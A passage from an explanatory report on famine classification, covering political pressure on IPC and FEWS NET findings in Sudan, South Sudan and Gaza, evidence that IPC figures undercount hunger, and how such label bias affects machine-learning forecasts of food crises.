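It is hard to believe that so many places had a large share of their people in Phase 4 and no one in Phase 5. Food aid could produce this pattern only if it reached exactly the neediest households, and aid in South Sudan was nowhere near that well targeted. But the pattern may have a partly innocent explanation, because the usual survey measures barely distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5, and cautious analysts may leave Phase 5 empty when their evidence is weak. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the figures were wrong, but weaker evidence that political pressure was the cause.

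### Disputing, delaying and leaving

Decision-makers see the results before publication, which gives officials who dislike them a chance to demand changes or delay the report. Maxwell and Hailey heard of several cases where authorities suppressed a whole report, and many more where they required changes. Delay alone can be harmful, since a finding published after the lean season is of little use to people who needed food during it.

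Pressure can continue after publication. *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IPC removed its assessment of Myanmar from its website because it feared for the researchers' safety. Representatives of the military junta had warned aid workers against releasing data on hunger.

A government can also stop cooperating, as Ethiopia did after the IPC found in 2021 that 350,000 people there were in Phase 5. Abdelaziz and colleagues report that the government disliked the finding but do not give its own reasons for stopping. Ethiopia was also among the countries without comparable figures for 2025, though the cause may be different.

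A government that leaves the IPC deprives it of official data and of local analysts who work for the state. But the IPC can still publish, and the government can no longer take part in the analysis. A government that wants a less severe classification may therefore do better to stay and chair the meetings.

Analysts can respond to pressure by publishing their own conclusions or by keeping private estimates. In Nigeria in 2016, the working group that used Cadre Harmonisé, the West African counterpart of the IPC, had not found a famine. FEWS NET reviewed rapid assessments from towns that the army had just recaptured from the armed group Boko Haram, and published its own conclusion that a famine had probably occurred there. In other cases, analysts and donors told Maxwell and Hailey that they kept two sets of figures, an official one and a private one with their real estimates. The private figures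 may help a donor decide where to send money, but they don't help anyone who relies on the published map.

### Pressure from funders

FEWS NET could publish its own view on Nigeria because it did not need the Nigerian government's consent. But it depends on funding from the United States, and donors have their own interests. Maxwell and Hailey found that donors wanted to see results from their aid, and that some were reluctant to look closely at whether their counter-terrorism restrictions were making hunger worse.

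Aid agencies also have reason to care about the figures, and some critics accuse them of inflating the number of people in need. In Nigeria, according to an earlier report from the same research project, donors would question whether the aid was working if the grades did not improve, but would have a reason to cut it if the grades improved too much.

Not all influence from donors is harmful. Maxwell and Hailey want donors to fund a survey only if the agency agrees to share its data within a fixed time. This rule would apply to every survey whatever the result, which makes it different from a funder asking for changes to one report after seeing its conclusions.

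### South Sudan, 2020

In late 2020, the Famine Review Committee concluded that famine was likely in Pibor county. The government insisted there was no famine, and the review reached a stand-off.

This account comes from *Hunger deaths aren't simply about famine or no famine* (The New Humanitarian, 2021), by seven specialists, four of whom sat on the committee. They were a party to the dispute, and they report the government's denial without detailed reasons for it. They also write that data on deaths were often missing in South Sudan because the authorities had not permitted collection across the country. The government was therefore partly responsible for the missing data that made the finding uncertain.

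The committee could still have been wrong, since "likely" meant it had inferred part of the case. The government could have countered with a survey or a specific criticism of the existing surveys. The IPC published the working group's findings and those of the external reviewers in a single document, so the public could see the committee's conclusion despite the stand-off.

The specialists thought the argument about famine distracted from a much larger problem. About 180,000 people in Pibor were probably experiencing famine, while 5.8 million people across South Sudan were in Phase 3 or 4. They noted that the famine declared in Unity State in 2017 accounted for only about 1% of deaths in the first four years of the country's civil war. A government that gets the word "famine" removed from a report may avoid most of the attention, even though most of the deaths occur outside the areas in famine.

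### Sudan, 2024 to 2026

Sudan's government led the IPC's working group in the country. After war broke out in April 2023 between the army, which backs the government, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, fighting disrupted data collection on both sides of the front. A Reuters investigation found that in 2024 the government obstructed the IPC's work and delayed by months a famine finding for Zamzam, a huge camp for displaced people in North Darfur.

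On 23 December 2024, the agriculture minister wrote to the IPC and the Famine Review Committee to suspend Sudan's participation. As Abdelaziz and colleagues report, he accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". He also gave more specific reasons:

- The forthcoming report lacked updated data on malnutrition.
- It lacked an assessment of crops from the recent rainy season, which he said had been successful.
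- The IPC might be unable to collect data in territory held by the RSF.

The IPC published its report the next day. It found famine in Zamzam and two other camps in North Darfur, and among residents and displaced people in the Western Nuba Mountains. JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* reports that the foreign ministry called the analysis speculative, complained of a lack of field data and said the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing. The agriculture minister said the IPC had ignored his comments on discrepancies in the report.

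The complaints about data deserved an answer, because old malnutrition figures can mislead and a new harvest can change a projection. But a good harvest in one part of Sudan does not feed a camp in another if fighting has cut the road between them or the people in the camp cannot afford the grain. The government had also helped create the shortage of evidence by obstructing the analysis, so it could not reasonably treat the gaps as proof that there was no famine.

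The government has since hardened its position. According to the state news agency's report in allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026), the agriculture minister, now Esmat Gureshi, told Carl Skau of the World Food Programme that the government refuses to let anyone carry out or publish food security analyses without its participation. Gureshi wants Sudanese institutions to help collect and verify the data. On 20 November 2026, Sudan's military leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, called rumours of famine "an integral part of the ongoing war".

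The government supports its case with harvest figures. It puts main cereal production at 5.25 million tonnes in 2025–26, 22% less than a year earlier but 27% more than in the first season of the war. It reports a sorghum surplus of 717,000 tonnes but an overall cereal deficit of nearly 3 million tonnes, most of which it expects Sudan's usual wheat imports to cover.

Even if these figures are right, they do not contradict the IPC. Gureshi ruled out shortages only in "secured areas". He also said insecurity had affected 20 million feddans (about 8.4 million hectares) of farmland in Darfur and Kordofan, and he accused the RSF of stopping farmers from planting and looting their crops. These are the regions the IPC is most worried about. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), an alert from October, describes worsening malnutrition there and severe drought across more than half the country. A UN report in allAfrica's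 *Sudan* (2026) gives child malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, in South Darfur, both above the famine threshold for malnutrition.

The 2026 food security report by Sudan's government describes talk of famine as psychological warfare meant to force a truce that would let the RSF regroup and rearm. This fear may be sincere, and the United States has been calling for a truce on humanitarian grounds. The fear is a reason to oppose a truce, but it has no bearing on how many children are malnourished.

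Sudan is still being classified despite the suspension. WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) summarises the latest full analysis, which put nearly 19.5 million people, about two in five of the population, in Phase 3 or above.

### The withdrawn alert on north Gaza

In December 2024, FEWS NET came under pressure from the agency that had created it and was funding it. On 23 December, FEWS NET published an alert on North Gaza Governorate, where it said Israel had imposed a near-total blockade on food. As Israel Hayom quotes the alert, FEWS NET judged that if the blockade continued, hunger and disease would "most likely" push deaths above the famine threshold between January and March. FEWS NET estimated that 65,000–75,000 people remained in the area.

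The next day, the US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, called the data "outdated and inaccurate". He put the population at 7,000–15,000. Israel's COGAT estimated 5,000–9,000, and UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, estimated 10,000–15,000. FEWS NET took the alert down that night.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which funded FEWS NET, confirmed that it had asked for the retraction. *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) gives the agency's explanation. USAID had noticed discrepancies in a draft's population estimates and some other data. It says that before Lew spoke out, it asked FEWS NET to address them and to explain how the uncertainty affected the famine projection. FEWS NET published without resolving the concerns. A spokesperson also told Jewish Insider that FEWS NET had not waited for a review committee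 to examine the alert (*USAID-backed report about famine in Gaza taken down after criticism*).

FEWS NET had written in the alert that its conclusion held even if only 10,000 people remained. The famine threshold is a death rate, so reaching it takes 2 deaths a day among 10,000 people and 15 among 75,000. Knickmeyer reports a forecast of between 2 and 15 deaths a day. That range comes from uncertainty about the population, and the death rate is the same at both ends.

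The population matters more for the food supply, because a fixed amount gives each person more when fewer people share it. Aid groups said only about a dozen trucks of food and water had reached the area since roughly October. If each truck carried 20 tonnes of dry food with 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and people ate it over 80 days, the trucks would have supplied 10.5 million kilocalories a day.

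| People remaining | Who gave this figure | Deaths per day at the famine threshold | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | COGAT, low estimate | 1 | 2,100 |
| 7,000 | Lew, low estimate | 1.4 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | FEWS NET's check; UNRWA, low estimate | 2 | 1,050 |
| 15,000 | Lew and UNRWA, high estimate | 3 | 700 |
| 75,000 | FEWS NET, high estimate | 15 | 140 |

Aid agencies usually plan for about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. The supply in this example would provide that much only at COGAT's lowest population estimate, and half as much for 10,000 people, so FEWS NET's claim is plausible if the aid groups were right about the trucks. The example leaves out food that people had stored, but the trucks also carried water, and 20 tonnes of food each is a generous assumption. Israel denied restricting aid and blamed aid agencies for failing to deliver hundreds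 of truckloads waiting at the crossings.

The IPC's definition of famine applies only to populations of at least 10,000. If COGAT was right that the area held fewer people than that, analysts could not have classified it as in famine even if everyone there was starving. Using a population estimate of 15,000 instead of 75,000 greatly changes how much food to send but probably has little effect on whether famine was likely, while using 7,000 instead of 15,000 could rule out a famine classification.

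USAID therefore had a reasonable technical point. It also had a procedural one, since analysts need a famine review before they publish a famine projection, and "most likely" is the wording of a projection. Critics were more concerned about who had intervened. Scott Paul of the aid group Oxfam America did not defend the data but said that Lew had used his political power to undermine an expert agency. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, suspected that the Biden administration was worried about its own support for Israel.

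### Telling a correction from interference

To tell a justified correction from interference, one can ask three questions:

1. Has the objector identified a specific error that other people can check?
2. Could correcting the error change the published conclusion?
3. Does the objector leave the decision to analysts or reviewers who are free to disagree?

A correction is justified only if the answer to all three questions is yes. If the answer to the third is no, the objector is interfering even if the objection is correct, because the analysts would have had to accept a bad objection too.

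| | Specific error? | Could it change the conclusion? | Decision left to independent analysts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan, 2020 | None in the committee members' account | Cannot be judged without a specific error | No, the government held out against the review |
| Sudan, 2024 | Partly: old malnutrition data and no crop assessment | Possibly, but a national harvest says little about five local areas | No, the government obstructed the work and then withdrew |
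| North Gaza, 2024 | Yes, the population estimate | Yes, if fewer than 10,000 people remained | No, the funder asked for a retraction |

South Sudan's denial looks like interference, although the committee members may have left out a specific objection the government raised. A government is entitled to disagree with a review and record its dissent, but not to keep surveyors out and then reject a finding when those surveyors could have supplied the missing evidence.

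Sudan is the clearest case of government pressure. Some of the government's criticisms were worth checking, and the IPC should answer such criticisms whoever makes them. But since 2024 the government has moved from criticising particular data to claiming a veto over every analysis, including those it has not seen. No new survey could satisfy that demand unless the government agreed to take part.

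The Gaza alert is the hardest to judge. If USAID's account is accurate, it raised a real problem before publication and FEWS NET ignored it. A funder may reasonably object when a project it pays for publishes a figure that could be several times too high. But USAID belonged to a government that was arming Israel, and FEWS NET depended on USAID for money, so FEWS NET could not easily refuse a request to retract. USAID's criticism was justified, but asking for a retraction was interference. USAID could instead have published its objections and asked the Famine Review Committee to examine the alert. FEWS NET could then have issued a revised version with separate results for populations of 7,000, 15,000 and 75,000.

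## Whether a published phase is a true label

Machine-learning models for forecasting food crises learn from examples. Each example pairs information about an area, such as rainfall, food prices and conflict, with a label, which is the phase that analysts gave the area at the time. The model learns to predict the label, and researchers test it by comparing its forecasts with labels not used in training. *Predicting food crises using news streams* took its labels from FEWS NET, which had classified districts in 37 countries. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* combines IPC and FEWS NET phases for training models.

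Researchers can check a rainfall forecast against a rain gauge, but nobody can observe food insecurity directly. A published phase is the classification that a group of analysts agreed on, often from conflicting evidence. If the analysts tend to err in one direction, a model trained on their classifications will tend to err the same way, and the usual tests against those classifications will not show it.

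### How much judgement goes into a label

*Inside the black box*, a study of 1,849 IPC area assessments from 15 countries, checked the published phases against the IPC manual. In 97% of cases, the phase was within the range that the survey indicators allowed. But the indicators for a single area typically spanned two or three phases. In areas that working groups put in Phase 2, 48% of the indicators pointed to Phase 2 and 43% to Phase 3 or 4. Many of these groups could have chosen Phase 3 and still followed the manual.

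The study also used regression to estimate how much weight working groups gave to each indicator. The weights differed between countries, and between rounds of analysis in the same country. Together, the indicators explained only about half of the variation in the share of people in Phase 3+. Some of the rest may reflect good local knowledge, such as news of a harvest that came in after the survey. But if two areas have the same survey results and different labels, a model can learn why only if the reason is in its data.

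An older study, FANTA's *Comparing Household Food Consumption Indicators to Inform Acute Food Insecurity Phase Classification*, found that adjusting the cut-offs could raise agreement between pairs of indicators from 42.7% to at most 61.4%.

Even a death rate can depend on a choice of method. *Anatomy of a famine* describes a 2017 survey in Ayod County, South Sudan, that initially found 2.03 deaths per 10,000 people per day, excluding deaths from injury. This was just above the famine threshold of 2. In the final report, the surveyors extended the period they asked about from 107 to 126 days, and the rate fell to 1.89.

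Researchers have rarely tried to check phases against direct observation. For Feinstein International Center's *Classifying Acute Food Insecurity Using the Household Hunger Scale*, interviewers visited badly affected households, questioned them in depth, noted their living conditions and assigned each household a phase. According to *Inside the black box*, the interviewers still found it extremely difficult to tell Phase 4 from Phase 5.

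### The belief that the figures are too high

In 2021 the IPC approached a group of American researchers about evaluating its work, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. In 2022 it commissioned from them the first external study of the accuracy of its classifications. The researchers, Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson, Kathy Baylis and Chungmann Kim, published their main findings in *Nature Food* in 2025 as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*.

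In initial interviews with 21 people who knew the IPC well, including its staff, working group members and donors, a common view was that the population figures were regularly and substantially inflated. One donor said that working groups had an incentive to exaggerate the number of people in crisis to attract funding. A former working group member thought the phases were generally right but the numbers of people were probably too high. Interviewees also raised concerns that some participants in the IPC process pushed for higher figures in particular areas, as political patronage or to benefit the organisations working there. No interviewee complained that the IPC was too cautious about Phase 3 or 4.

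The researchers then tested this belief on 9,394 area assessments from 2017 to 2023. These covered 917 million people in 33 countries, counting the border region shared by El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras as a country. For 1,849 of the assessments, the same ones that *Inside the black box* examined, they also had the survey results the working groups used.

### The bunching test

If working groups inflated their figures to attract aid, an unusual number of areas should be at or just above the 20% threshold for Phase 3; if they were cautious, an unusual number should be just below it. Economists use the same test to find taxpayers who keep their income just under a tax threshold. The test assumes that, across thousands of areas, the true shares of hungry people would form a smooth curve with no jump at 20%, but it doesn't require knowing what those shares are.

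The researchers applied the test as follows:

1. They sorted the areas by the published share of people in Phase 3+, in steps of five percentage points, because most working groups round to the nearest 5%.
2. They fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-degree polynomial) to the number of areas at each step. They did this four times, leaving out the 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% step in turn, so that a distortion at that step would not affect the curve.
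3. They averaged the four curves to estimate how many areas would be at each step if the threshold did not exist.
4. They compared these estimates with the actual numbers.

| Published share in Phase 3+ | Areas compared with the number expected |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% was about as large as the three shortfalls combined. The researchers concluded that working groups had rated areas below the Phase 3 threshold that belonged above it, and estimated that this left out 16.3 million people. The 46% surplus is relative to the expected number of areas, so slightly under a third of the areas published at 15% were surplus (0.46 ÷ 1.46). It does not mean that 46% of all Phase 2 areas should have been in Phase 3.

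Rounding does not seem to explain the result, since unrounded figures also cluster between 17% and 19%. But two details make the interpretation less certain. There was almost no shortfall at 20%, where one would expect the largest if analysts were just moving borderline areas under the line. There were also fewer areas than expected at 10%, so some of the surplus at 15% may have come from below. Allowing for this slightly lowered the researchers' estimate of the undercount near the line, from 5.7% to 4.95% of the people in Phase 3+ in that range.

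The test is still good evidence that working groups don't routinely push areas over the 20% threshold to attract aid. It showed no surplus of areas at 20%, which that practice would have produced.

### Comparing the figures with the surveys

The bunching test only covers areas near the threshold. To estimate the total undercount, the researchers used the 1,849 assessments with survey results and calculated two alternatives to each published figure. One was the simple average of the shares that the indicators put in Phase 3+. The other was the highest of those shares, on the principle that anyone short of food by any measure should count.

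The results for 45 areas of Afghanistan in March 2021 show how much the indicators can disagree.

| Measure | Average share of people in Phase 3+ |
|---|---|
| Food Consumption Score | 77% |
| Livelihood coping | 52% |
| Household Dietary Diversity Score | 33% |
| Household Hunger Scale | 31% |
| Reduced Coping Strategies Index | 15% |
| Average of the five | 42% |
| Working group's published figure | 34% |

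Across all 1,849 assessments, the working groups put 226.9 million people in Phase 3+. The average of the indicators gave 293.1 million, and the highest indicator gave 488.2 million. The average, which the researchers prefer, implies that the working groups missed 66.2 million people, more than one in five of those in crisis. The published figures were more often below the average than above it in 25 of the 27 rounds of analysis.

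The gap was larger where the indicators disagreed more. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*, Baylis suggests that working groups worry about being accused of exaggeration, so "when in doubt, they undercount". If so, the belief that the figures are inflated may help to make them too low. But the researchers estimate that marking areas down around the 20% threshold accounts for only about 4.3 million of the 66.2 million people.

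### Is the average closer to the truth?

The study shows that working groups usually publish lower figures than a simple average of their own survey data. This gap shows that they undercount hungry people only if the average is closer to the truth than the published figures, and the IPC trains its analysts not to use a simple average.

The average depends on which indicators a survey includes. In the Afghan example, leaving out the Food Consumption Score lowers the average from 42% to 33%, slightly below the working group's figure, so the undercount disappears. Analysts can have good reasons to discount that score, as in Tete, where they judged that it misclassified a normal but monotonous diet as a crisis. But leaving out the Reduced Coping Strategies Index instead would raise the average to 48%. The researchers repeated their analysis without each indicator in turn, and the averages generally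 remained above the published figures. The overall result therefore does not depend on one bad indicator, although the result for a particular country might.

Analysts may also lower a figure because they expect food aid to arrive. The researchers could test this only in Afghanistan, where they found at most a weak link between aid and the size of the gap.

A more serious problem is that the researchers treat the survey results as accurate. If families exaggerate their hunger to interviewers in the hope of receiving aid, the average will be too high, and a working group that lowers it may be correcting an error. The researchers cannot tell from their data whether a group is doing this or being too cautious. The donors could therefore be partly right about the surveys even if their suspicion of the working groups is wrong.

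Rose and Collins (2025) found a similar result in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, which compares IPC figures with those from CARI, a formula that the World Food Programme uses to classify households. Across 1,044 areas in 11 countries, CARI put an average of 42% of people in the equivalent of Phase 3+, while the IPC put 29% there. CARI was higher in most countries, but in Zimbabwe it gave 17% and the IPC 26%. The study only partly confirms the earlier result, because CARI also averages indicators and shares three of them with the IPC. The World Food Programme also sponsored the study and has an interest in showing that its formula is useful. Rose and Collins write that which system is nearer the true figure "cannot be known."

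"One in five" is therefore best read as the gap between two ways of using the same surveys. The bunching result is more solid because it doesn't depend on the average. Together, the two results make it more likely that working groups undercount than overcount, but the true error could be well below or above a fifth.

The IPC also had an interest in the result, since a finding that its figures are too low helps it answer accusations of exaggeration. But it published the researchers' full 93-page report, *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, which is partly critical. In a summary, EDGE Lab (2024), Baylis's research group, calls the consensus process "idiosyncratic" and questions whether its results are comparable. The researchers recommended that the IPC review its indicator cut-offs, consider giving working groups an automated analysis alongside their own, and repeat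 the study in five years.

### How the error passes into a model

Suppose ten areas have between 18% and 24% of their people in Phase 3+, with few in Phase 4. The analysts are confident about most areas but unsure about D to G, which are at or just above the 20% threshold. To be safe, they mark all four down to 19%.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
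| True share | 18% | 19% | 19% | 20% | 20% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| True phase | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Published share | 18% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Published phase | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a model can work out the true share perfectly from rainfall, prices and conflict, and researchers train it on the published phases. It will learn that Phase 3 starts somewhere between 21% and 22%, because that is where the labels change. The researchers then test this model and a second one, which uses the correct threshold of 20%, on ten new areas. These areas have the same true shares as before, and the same analysts have graded them in the same way.

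| | Correct according to the published phases | Correct according to the true phases |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on published phases | 10 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 |
| Model using the correct threshold | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The researchers can see only the middle column. They will conclude that the trained model is perfect, although it misses four of the seven areas in crisis, and they will reject the better model. Testing on new areas does not help, because the new labels contain the same error.

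More training data would not correct a consistent tendency by analysts to mark areas down. Many random mistakes in both directions would cancel out over thousands of examples, but with a consistent bias, the model would only learn the bias more reliably from a larger dataset.

The error could also vary more between areas than in this example. Working groups were more cautious where the indicators disagreed. If indicators disagree more often in, say, areas cut off by fighting, a model could learn to forecast a lower phase there than in other areas where people are equally hungry. The undercounting study did not test forecasting models, so it does not show whether this happens in practice.

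In the example, six areas are published at 19% and none at 20% or 21%, a clue that is lost in a dataset containing only phases. *Inside the black box* suggests that modellers take the population figures into account. A model trained on the percentages would still be wrong about areas D to G, but by one or two points rather than a whole phase. It would also reproduce any broader undercount. In the 1,849 assessments, working groups put 30.5% of people in Phase 3+, while the average of the indicators implies about 39%.

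Researchers cannot simply correct the labels, because the study estimates how many people are missing overall but cannot identify where. Raising every figure by the same proportion would introduce errors into labels that were right. The estimate also may not apply to FEWS NET's labels, because the study covered only IPC assessments and FEWS NET's analysts do not have to reach a consensus with other agencies.

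How much the bias matters depends on what the forecast is for. An aid agency whose funding depends on the next IPC phase may want to know what the working group will publish. The published phase is the right label for that purpose, even if it is too low. An agency trying to find hungry people the working groups have missed needs other evidence, because a model trained on published phases will tend to miss them too.

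## How a model predicts a phase

A model uses figures about a district, such as its rainfall and food prices, to estimate the probability that analysts will put the district in a certain phase some months later. In November, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) described the most wide-ranging model of this kind in *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre led the work, and the co-authors include staff of the IPC's Global Support Unit, the World Bank and OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The IPC co-author, Chungmann Kim, also worked on the study that found undercounting in IPC figures.

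### The dataset

The dataset has a row for every month from June 2007 to May 2024 in each of 5,508 districts across 80 countries. Each row can hold 83 inputs and two labels, the IPC phase and the FEWS NET phase. IPC phases cover 49 countries from 2017, and FEWS NET phases cover 28 from 2011, with gaps between assessments. As a result, 87% of the rows have no IPC phase and 81% have no FEWS NET phase. In a typical training run, the models learned from 28 countries with IPC labels or 15 with FEWS NET labels. Anyone could compute a forecast for a country with no past phases, but they would have no recorded phases to check it against.

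The labels come from *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset*, which matches each graded area to the district it overlaps most. The dataset repeats an IPC phase for every month in which the analysis was valid, but uses a FEWS NET phase only for the month it describes. One IPC workshop can therefore produce several identical rows for the same district. A typical training run had about 30,000 rows with IPC labels, but these represent far fewer separate judgements.

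The two sets of labels also differ in severity. The compilers found 12,618 cases, in 22 countries, where both systems had graded the same district in the same month, and FEWS NET's grade tended to be lower. Where the IPC had given Phase 3, FEWS NET had given Phase 2 about as often as Phase 3, so about half of these cases were crises according to the IPC but not FEWS NET. Machefer and colleagues therefore trained separate models for the two systems.

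### The inputs

The 83 inputs fall into six groups.

| Group | Main inputs | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and crops | Rainfall, soil moisture, temperature, and how much sunlight plants absorb, as seen from satellites | District, every ten days |
| Conflict | Violent events and deaths; people displaced by conflict | District and month for events; country for displacement |
| Economy | Local food prices, world food prices, growth in national income | District and month for local prices; country and year for growth |
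| Disaster risk | Droughts, floods and storms; the INFORM Risk Index, which scores each country's risk of humanitarian crisis | Province and month for disasters; country and year for the index |
| Household surveys | Shares of households with a poor or borderline Food Consumption Score, or a high Reduced Coping Strategies Index | Province and month |
| Population | Total, urban and rural population | District, every five years |

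Some of these need a lot of preparation. To summarise a year of rain in one number, the researchers weight each ten-day period by the product of two factors. The first is the share of local cropland or pasture normally growing at that time of year, so rain in the middle of the dry season counts for little. The second falls steadily from 1 for the latest period to 1/36 for the earliest. Rain that fell six months ago, in a period with a growing share of 80%, gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For rain and soil moisture, they also shift the growing calendar by a month, because moisture matters before the season starts.

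Among the other inputs, local food prices are estimates from a World Bank machine-learning model, and the economic growth figure is always two years old because a newer one is often unavailable.

None of the 83 inputs measures food aid, so if a district's phase worsens because agencies cut rations, the inputs contain no direct sign of the cause. Household surveys might show the change, but 83% of the rows have no survey figures.

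### Missing data

Local prices are missing from about a third of the rows and the INFORM index from about two fifths. Keeping only complete rows would have cut a typical training run with IPC labels from about 30,000 rows in 28 countries to fewer than 10,000 in 14. It would also have changed the share of districts in Phase 3+, from 42% to 30% with IPC labels and from 10% to 40% with FEWS NET labels. The researchers therefore tested models on both the complete rows and a larger set that included rows with up to 20% of their inputs missing.

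The researchers filled some gaps in the data before training. For missing prices, they drew a straight line between the known values on either side, so an estimate for February may depend partly on the March price, which a forecaster working in February would not have. The researchers acknowledge the problem but expect it to be minor, because the gaps are short and prices change smoothly. That is plausible when prices are stable, but less so when they suddenly double.

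Missing displacement figures were entered as zero, so a country where nobody had counted the displaced looks the same in the data as one with no displacement.

### Choosing a target and a lead time

Machefer and colleagues tried three targets, each with a yes-or-no answer:

- Crisis occurrence: will the district be in Phase 3 or worse?
- Emergency occurrence: will it be in Phase 4 or worse?
- Crisis escalation: will it enter Phase 3 or worse, or move to a more severe phase if it is already there?

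They continued only with crisis occurrence because the models did not perform well enough on the others, mainly for lack of examples. In half of the test periods, fewer than 5% of the records were positive cases of emergency or escalation. A typical test period with FEWS NET labels had 2,273 records, of which 45, about 2%, were in Phase 4 or worse. A model that never predicted an emergency would be right about 98% of the time but useless. Neighbouring districts also often suffer from the same drought or war, so the 45 records are not all independent.

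Because of this choice, a high probability of Phase 3+ does not distinguish a crisis from a famine, or a new crisis from an old one. Many of the positive cases are old crises. Yemeni districts were in Phase 3+ in 96% of the FEWS NET test records, so predicting a crisis there gives an aid agency almost no new information. Escalation is closer to what an agency wants to be warned about, but it is one of the targets that had too few examples.

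The lead time is the gap between the latest inputs and the month being forecast. For a three-month forecast, the researchers train the model on pairs such as January's inputs and April's phase. They train separate models for six and nine months, pairing January's inputs with the phases in July and October. They also train each model with and without the last published phase as an input. Leaving it out shows what a model could do where analysts have not worked recently, or where a government has stopped them.

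### How gradient-boosted trees work

The researchers used gradient-boosted trees for most of their analysis. *Potential and limitations of machine learning modeling for forecasting Acute Food Insecurity* (2025), a review of the field, had recommended them as a good compromise between complexity and performance. The method builds on the decision tree, which sorts past records into groups by a series of tests and predicts from what happened in each group.

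The table shows an invented tree for 1,000 past records. Three months later, 400 of these districts were in Phase 3+.

| Food prices well above normal? | Second test | Records | In Phase 3+ three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rain below normal | 200 | 160 (80%) |
| Yes | Rain normal or better | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| No | Fighting in the past month | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| No | No fighting | 500 | 90 (18%) |

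A computer builds the tree by trying many cut-offs on each input and keeping the one that best separates crises from other outcomes. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. In this tree, rainfall matters only where prices are already high. A formula that added a fixed number of points for low rainfall everywhere would not capture that.

One small tree is crude, since it gives all 200 districts in the first row the same 80%. Gradient boosting combines hundreds of trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the previous ones:

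1. Every record starts with the same forecast, the overall share in crisis, which is 40%.
2. The computer calculates the errors. A district that was in crisis has an error of +60 percentage points, and one that was not has an error of −40.
3. It fits a tree to these errors. In the group with high prices and low rain, the average error is +40 points (80 − 40).
4. It applies only a small part of the correction. At a learning rate of 0.05, one of the two values that Machefer and colleagues tried, the forecast for this group rises by 2 points, to 42%.
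5. It recalculates the errors, fits another tree, and repeats.

If the second tree had the same splits, the forecast for this group would rise to 43.9%, and after many trees it would approach 80%. But each new tree can use different splits. A later one might separate the districts in this group that also have many displaced people, and raise their forecasts further. Small steps make it less likely that the model will fit accidents in the training data. (Real models add up the corrections on a log-odds scale and then convert the total to a probability, which keeps it between 0 and 100%.)

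Machefer and colleagues allowed up to 300 or 600 trees and required at least 20 or 50 records in each final group. They reduced the 83 inputs to between 20 and 50, favouring those closely related to the target that did not duplicate one another. They used a version of the method that learns, at each split, which branch should receive records with no value for the input used there.

To make a forecast, the computer passes a district's current figures through every tree and adds up the corrections. The output might be a 72% probability that the district will be in Phase 3+ in April. Someone has to decide how high the probability must be to count as a warning.

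The researchers also tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. It did slightly better than the trees, but they used the trees to study the inputs because calculating exactly how each input affects the output is much quicker for trees.

### Earlier models of phases

Before 2025, researchers who modelled phases relied almost entirely on FEWS NET, which has the longer archive. In 2020 the World Bank published two models that treated past phases differently. In *Predicting Food Crises*, Andree, Chamorro Elizondo and colleagues used a random forest, which averages many independently built decision trees, to predict outbreaks of crisis in individual districts from food prices, satellite data and conflict. They left out past phases. As some of the researchers explain in the World Bank's *Modeling food crises*, this let them forecast whenever new prices and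 rainfall figures arrived, without waiting for the next assessment.

The World Bank's other model predicted how a country's population would be distributed across the phases, mainly from its past distribution. It could represent how crises persist and how bad the worst plausible year might be, but only at the national level and in countries that FEWS NET covered.

In *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021), Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger searched 11.2 million English-language news articles for early signs of crisis. They started with 13 keywords, including "famine", and used language software to find the causes that journalists mentioned alongside them. For example, the software extracted "floods" and "pests" from a sentence about possible famine in Pibor, where both had ravaged crops. The researchers added terms from 93 academic works and others with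 similar meanings, for a total of about 1,950, then kept the 167 that helped to predict the phase. For each of these terms, the model's input was the share of a month's articles that mentioned both the term and the district.

News can reveal events that standard databases miss. In the Somali district of Jamaame, articles mentioning conflict became more frequent five months before it reached Phase 4 in July 2011, while the conflict data used in the comparison showed no deaths there until the summer of 2012. But the method depends on journalists writing about a district in English, and remote districts may get little coverage until a crisis is severe. The published version, *Predicting food crises using news streams*, extended the forecasts from three months to 12.

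In *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning* (2024), Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues used boosted trees to predict the average phase, weighted by population, in each of 213 areas of Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. A forecast could therefore be 2.6 instead of yes or no. They built 21 models, one for each combination of seven lead times and three kinds of livelihood (herding, crop farming and a mixture of the two). Their inputs included past phases, locust swarms and sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific Oceans, which influence East African rainfall months later. Unlike Machefer and colleagues, they also included FEWS NET's marker for areas that would probably have been a phase worse without food aid.

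### Models with other targets

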